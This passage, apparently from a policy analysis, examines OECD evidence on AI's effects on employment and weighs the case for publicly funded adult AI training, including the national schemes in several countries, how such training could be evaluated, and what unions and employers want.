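The OECD's June 2026 *Economic Outlook*, its first after Scarpetta became Chief Economist, reported "no signs of widespread labour displacement" from AI at the industry level. Lichtenberg (2026) adds in *OECD warns of ‘scarring effects,’ recession scenarios* that unemployment among people aged 20 to 30 in exposed jobs rose by roughly 3 percentage points in 2025. He does not attribute this figure to the OECD or any other source, so it should not be treated as an OECD finding. The lines he quotes from Scarpetta's editorial are about the conflict in the Middle East and supply chains,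 not AI.

This evidence supports Lassébie's priority for low-skilled workers. The 2026 brief found them at greater risk, and workers without secondary education were among the most likely to fear losing their job to AI. The same *Outlook* also lends some support to training higher-skilled staff, since it describes a shortage of workers with digital skills as an emerging barrier to adopting AI.

Her case for older workers now looks weaker as an argument that they are most at risk from AI. Nearly half of the firms that linked staff cuts to AI said beginners had suffered more than experienced staff. People aged 55 to 64 also accounted for about two-thirds of the rise in the OECD's employment rate between early 2024 and early 2026, while the rate for those under 25 fell. Older workers may still need training because they have weaker digital skills and get less training, but that is a reason to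 design courses around the skills people lack rather than their age.

Recent graduates fit neither of Lassébie's reasons well. They have too much schooling to count as low-skilled and are too junior to decide how a firm uses AI. If AI now handles the simple cases that junior staff used to learn on, graduates may lack experience rather than training, and experience is much harder to get from a course than from a first job.

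## Scarpetta's case for lifelong learning and the evidence on training policy

Scarpetta supported training in his 2023 editorial and the launch slides, but the detailed argument about who should pay for it, and why, is in Lassébie's chapter.

The *Economic Outlook* has included advice on AI and jobs since Scarpetta became Chief Economist, though the advice is the OECD's and not a quotation from him. According to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026), the OECD found no evidence in the 4 December 2026 edition that AI had reduced overall employment, but wanted policymakers to "stand ready" to support people moving between jobs.

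The December *Outlook* also gives a reason to train people who are keeping their jobs. The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth, provided people use it more widely and intensively. Fewer than 10% of people use AI every day, and most firms that have adopted it haven't reorganised their work around it.

### Why firms might train too little

Lassébie thinks governments' main role in AI skills is in schools, colleges and universities. To justify publicly funded adult training on grounds other than equity, she needs a reason why firms would train less than is good for society.

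One possible reason is that other people share the benefit. Suppose a course costs a firm 1,000 and is worth 800 to it in higher output. The course is also worth 500 to others, perhaps because some trainees later take their skills to new employers. The firm would lose 200, so it declines, even though the course's total value of 1,300 exceeds its cost. If the government pays 300 towards the course, the firm gains 100 and everyone else gains 200. Any subsidy between 200 and 500 leaves both sides better off.

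Lassébie suggests that training for managers may have this kind of wider benefit, since society gains if managers introduce AI in a trustworthy way. In its July 2026 report, *Skills in the AI Age*, the OECD adds that firms may hold back on training because trained staff could leave or the returns are uncertain.

Who receives the 500 also matters. If it goes to the trainee as higher pay, she has a reason to pay part of the cost of training, and a loan might work as well as a grant. If it goes to customers or other firms, neither she nor her employer has a reason to pay for the training.

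The other possible reason is poor information. Suppose the course is worth 1,200 to the firm, but the manager thinks it is worth 800. The firm still declines, but accurate information would change the manager's mind without any subsidy. Lassébie expects this problem to be particularly important for AI. In the 2022 survey, 95% of workers in finance and 93% in manufacturing had heard of AI, but 52% and 60%, respectively, found the term difficult to explain. She concludes that information barriers call for awareness campaigns, not public funding of courses. The survey answers predate ChatGPT, however, and someone who can't define AI may still know which course would be useful.

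Lassébie admits that the market failure is still unproven. Proving it would require estimates of what real courses are worth to the firm and to everyone else, which the OECD's surveys don't provide.

### Skills as a barrier to adopting AI

As indirect evidence, Lassébie cites the roughly 40% of employers in finance and manufacturing who told the OECD that a lack of skills was a barrier to adopting AI. In the United States, Germany and Austria, almost half said so.

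The OECD's later brief, *AI and skills*, describes the 40% figure in two incompatible ways. In the text, the OECD attributes it to employers that had not yet adopted AI and calls a lack of skills their main reason. But according to the note under the chart, interviewers asked all employers whether a lack of skills had "ever been a barrier". They also asked about high costs, government regulation and doubts about the technology, so an employer could name several barriers. The note is more reliable because it gives the wording of the question. The 40% can therefore include firms that struggled to find the skills and then adopted AI anyway, so it doesn't show how many firms a lack of skills was still holding back.

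Even without this confusion, the figure would be weak evidence of market failure. The firm in the example could name skills as a barrier after turning down a course worth 800 to it and 500 to others. It could also do so if the course were worth nothing to others, and turning it down would then be the right decision for society too.

Training would also solve only some of the problems firms have adopting AI. A 2020 European Commission survey cited by Lassébie found that firms' existing staff lacked skills and that firms had difficulty hiring people who had them. Organisations that help firms adopt AI told OECD researchers that managers often don't see how AI could solve problems at their workplace, and underestimate how much they would have to reorganise. A short course could help those managers, but it would do less for a firm with incomplete data or staff who distrust AI. Lassébie accepts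 that training can't fully solve either problem.

### Free courses, tax credits and learning accounts

Governments can run courses, pay employers to train people or give workers money for training. The method affects who takes part, because an employer and a worker may choose different courses.

Finland's Elements of AI, from the University of Helsinki and MinnaLearn, is a free online course that explains AI to non-experts. Its organisers wanted to train 1% of the Finnish population, comfortably exceeded that target and expanded to other European countries. Hungary set a similar target of about 100,000 people for a beginners' course lasting two to three hours. According to the OECD's *Adult training supply to support AI adoption and use*, 300,000 Hungarian speakers completed it in the autumn of the 2022–23 school year. Adding another learner to online courses like these costs little, but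 learners have to find them, make time for them and be comfortable with a computer. Low-skilled and older workers are the least likely to manage all three.

Italy's Training 4.0, in place in 2021 and 2022, gave employers a tax credit for training in digital technologies such as data analytics and robotics. It covered trainees' wages as well as course fees, consultants, travel and materials. Firms of any size or sector could claim it. The rate was higher for disadvantaged employees, which gave employers a reason to train people they might otherwise have overlooked, but employers still chose whom to train.

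A tax credit also goes to firms that would have trained their staff anyway. Suppose 100 firms each claim 300 for the course in the earlier example, and 80 of them would have run it without help. The government spends 30,000, but the 20 extra courses are worth only 10,000 to people outside the firms. Most of the money raises the profits of the other 80 firms.

Germany pays towards both courses and wages. For small firms, the support generally covers all training costs and 75% of wages during the course. Low-skilled workers have a legal right to catch up on vocational qualifications, and the state can then pay up to 100% of their wages at firms of any size. Courses must last at least 120 hours, which may suit someone changing occupation but excludes the webinars and workshops that firms typically use to introduce a new AI tool.

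France gives more of the choice to workers. The state funds a personal account, the *Compte personnel de formation*, in which people build up training credits over their careers. Because the account belongs to the worker, it can help people in temporary or low-paid jobs whose employers would not send them on a course. Singapore gives citizens aged 25 and over an opening training credit of 500 Singapore dollars and adds 4,000 when they turn 40. In October 2024, Korea introduced vouchers worth up to 350,000 won a year for about 10,000 adults aged 30 and over to take AI and digital courses.

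Learning accounts get around an employer's fear that trained staff will leave, but they don't give anyone time to study. Lack of time is the biggest obstacle to adult learning, according to the OECD's *What can be done*. Ireland and Estonia, which are among the countries where participation has improved most over the past decade, combined financial incentives with training leave, employer involvement and quality checks.

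For low-skilled adults, Lassébie recommends personal guidance and modular courses as well as financial support. In Switzerland, learners can take a single module or combine several into a full programme. Italy's provincial adult education centres assess what people already know and shorten their courses accordingly. Australia has offered people aged 40 and over career guidance and, once they had drawn up a career plan, up to 2,200 Australian dollars for training. Only 4,256 people took part in 2022–23, at an average cost of about 930 dollars per person. The guidance may help the people who receive it, but a scheme this small won't change much for older workers as a group.

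### How much of the training covers AI

Twenty-one governments replied to a questionnaire about adult learning and AI that the OECD sent in 2023. Fifteen offered workers and jobseekers financial help with training, and ten offered employers subsidies or tax deductions, but none of these schemes was specifically for AI skills. Fourteen countries did fund AI training programmes, but only seven had programmes in general AI literacy, compared with nine for AI professionals. Only five offered workers and jobseekers information or career guidance as part of their AI policies.

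It isn't obvious that governments should tie more of this money to AI. A warehouse worker at risk of automation might gain more from qualifying as an electrician than from taking an AI course, and a grant restricted to AI courses wouldn't pay for the electrician's training.

The OECD also searched course catalogues in four countries for AI terms in titles and descriptions. It found them in 5.5% of courses in Singapore, 2.5% in Germany, 0.6% in the United States and 0.3% in Australia. The OECD thinks these figures are probably underestimates, because a course can cover AI without mentioning it in the description, and the catalogues leave out employers' own training. But the search also picked up courses only loosely related to AI, such as one on design documents for interactive games. The share of courses is also a poor measure of the number of learners, since Hungary reached 300,000 people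 with a single course.

The OECD's *Bridging the AI skills gap* reports that AI courses have more entry requirements than the average course and that most teach advanced skills. Since under 1% of workers need such skills, these findings are a good reason to offer more beginners' courses, whatever the right total number of courses is.

*Skills in the AI Age* came out on 8 July 2026, according to MLex's *Governments must help workers better adapt to changes in AI age* (2026). In it, the OECD recommends linking subsidies and grants more directly to AI literacy and AI skills, particularly for people most at risk. It also calls for more career guidance, training for teachers, partnerships with industry, and flexible courses. For people who lose their jobs, it recommends combining retraining with help finding work, citing a 2.65 million euro programme for steelworkers in Liège, Belgium, some of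 whom became technical instructors.

Two of the recommendations are hard to reconcile. The OECD wants governments to encourage employer-led training, which is already the main form of adult learning, but it warns that outreach and targeted grants will have little effect if the system depends too much on employers. A subsidy to firms can increase total training and still miss people who have no employer or whose employer has no interest in training them. The report's figures on publicly funded AI training come from the 2023 questionnaire, so they can't show how governments have responded since.

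AI may make training easier to provide. Lassébie describes how the Flemish public employment service uses it to suggest skills jobseekers have left off their CVs, find occupations that need similar skills and identify people less likely to find work. Teaching software can skip material a learner already knows, which could help people with little time. Digital Watch's *OECD report highlights AI’s growing role in workforce training* adds that AI could help vocational schools update their courses faster. But low-skilled adults may struggle with the software, biased systems could steer them away from good courses, and learners who let a chatbot do their exercises may learn less. In 2023 Lassébie found no robust figures on how much training used AI.

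### Whether training works

Lassébie wrote in 2023 that information on successful policies for AI skills did not yet exist, because governments had not properly evaluated most of their AI strategies. In its later brief, the OECD says more confidently that employers' investment in training "pays off". Its evidence is that training was linked to better reported outcomes in the 2022 survey, but this doesn't show that training caused them.

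The survey questions were about how AI had changed people's jobs, not what the training had achieved. Firms may also have sent their most enthusiastic employees on courses, and those employees might have done well with AI anyway.

The results that governments and companies publish for individual training programmes often cover satisfaction or enrolment, which are easier to measure than success at work. In Japan, 96% of the 2,134 people in the first round of an online AI and data science programme were highly satisfied. At Deutsche Telekom, more than 80,000 employees chose to take a five-week introduction to AI. The company judges its training partly by the share of staff it classes as digital experts, which rose from 13% in 2020 to 22% in 2023. The AI course only began in 2023, so it can't explain most of that rise, and hiring could have contributed. These figures are good evidence that people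 want AI training, but not that it helps them keep a job or earn more.

To find out whether a course works, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Suppose 60% of people who complete a retraining course have a job a year later, compared with 55% of similar people who didn't get a place. The course has then raised employment by about 5 percentage points. When a course has more applicants than places, drawing lots for them creates two groups that should differ only by chance. For a learning account like Singapore's, researchers could compare people just below and just above the age at which they receive extra credit.

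Researchers also need to follow people for long enough, since someone on a full-time course may earn less at first. AI adds another difficulty, because a course that worked three years ago may prepare people for tasks that software now does. The United Kingdom's free Skills Bootcamps last up to 16 weeks and end with a job interview, which is valuable only while employers are still hiring for the job. One bootcamp prepares people for entry-level work as data technicians or analysts, and the 2026 surveys suggest that beginners are among those most at risk from AI.

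### What unions and employers want

The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) represents unions at the OECD. Its *Skills Outlook 2023* (2023), a response to the OECD report of the same name, welcomed the message that other measures should accompany investment in skills, "in particular, social protection". A worker who loses her job and needs six months to retrain can't make much use of a free course if she can't pay the rent. In *Skills in the AI Age*, the OECD similarly calls for unemployment insurance that gives people financial stability and works well with re-employment services.

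Employers also support training, but several firms in the OECD's case studies called for more government funding for AI education and training. They also thought that specialised skills should partly come from initial education. In *OECD urges to prepare for AI revolution*, a 2023 response from the HR services industry, the World Employment Confederation accepts that using AI will require training workers. The case-study firms had a clear interest in public funding, since it would give them skilled recruits at public expense. Their request may still be reasonable for general skills that many employers can use, but is less so for training on one company's own software.

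The OECD wants "shared responsibility among employers, workers and governments", which leaves open how much each should pay. It also says training should be part of a wider package that includes social dialogue and protections for workers' privacy and safety. Lassébie sees a practical role for unions, because low-skilled workers may trust them more than their employer when discussing what they need to learn. Unions and employers can also agree to retrain staff instead of making mass redundancies. But in 2023 she found that very few had negotiated agreements on AI, possibly because they lacked the knowledge and resources.

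Germany's skills development benefit is one way to share the cost of training. The employer pays for the course, and the benefit replaces 60% to 67% of the worker's net wage during training. Structural change must affect at least 20% of the firm's employees, and the firm needs a company or collective agreement, which gives workers' representatives some influence over the plan. But the benefit is only for people with long-term prospects at the same company, so it can't help those whose jobs the firm intends to cut.
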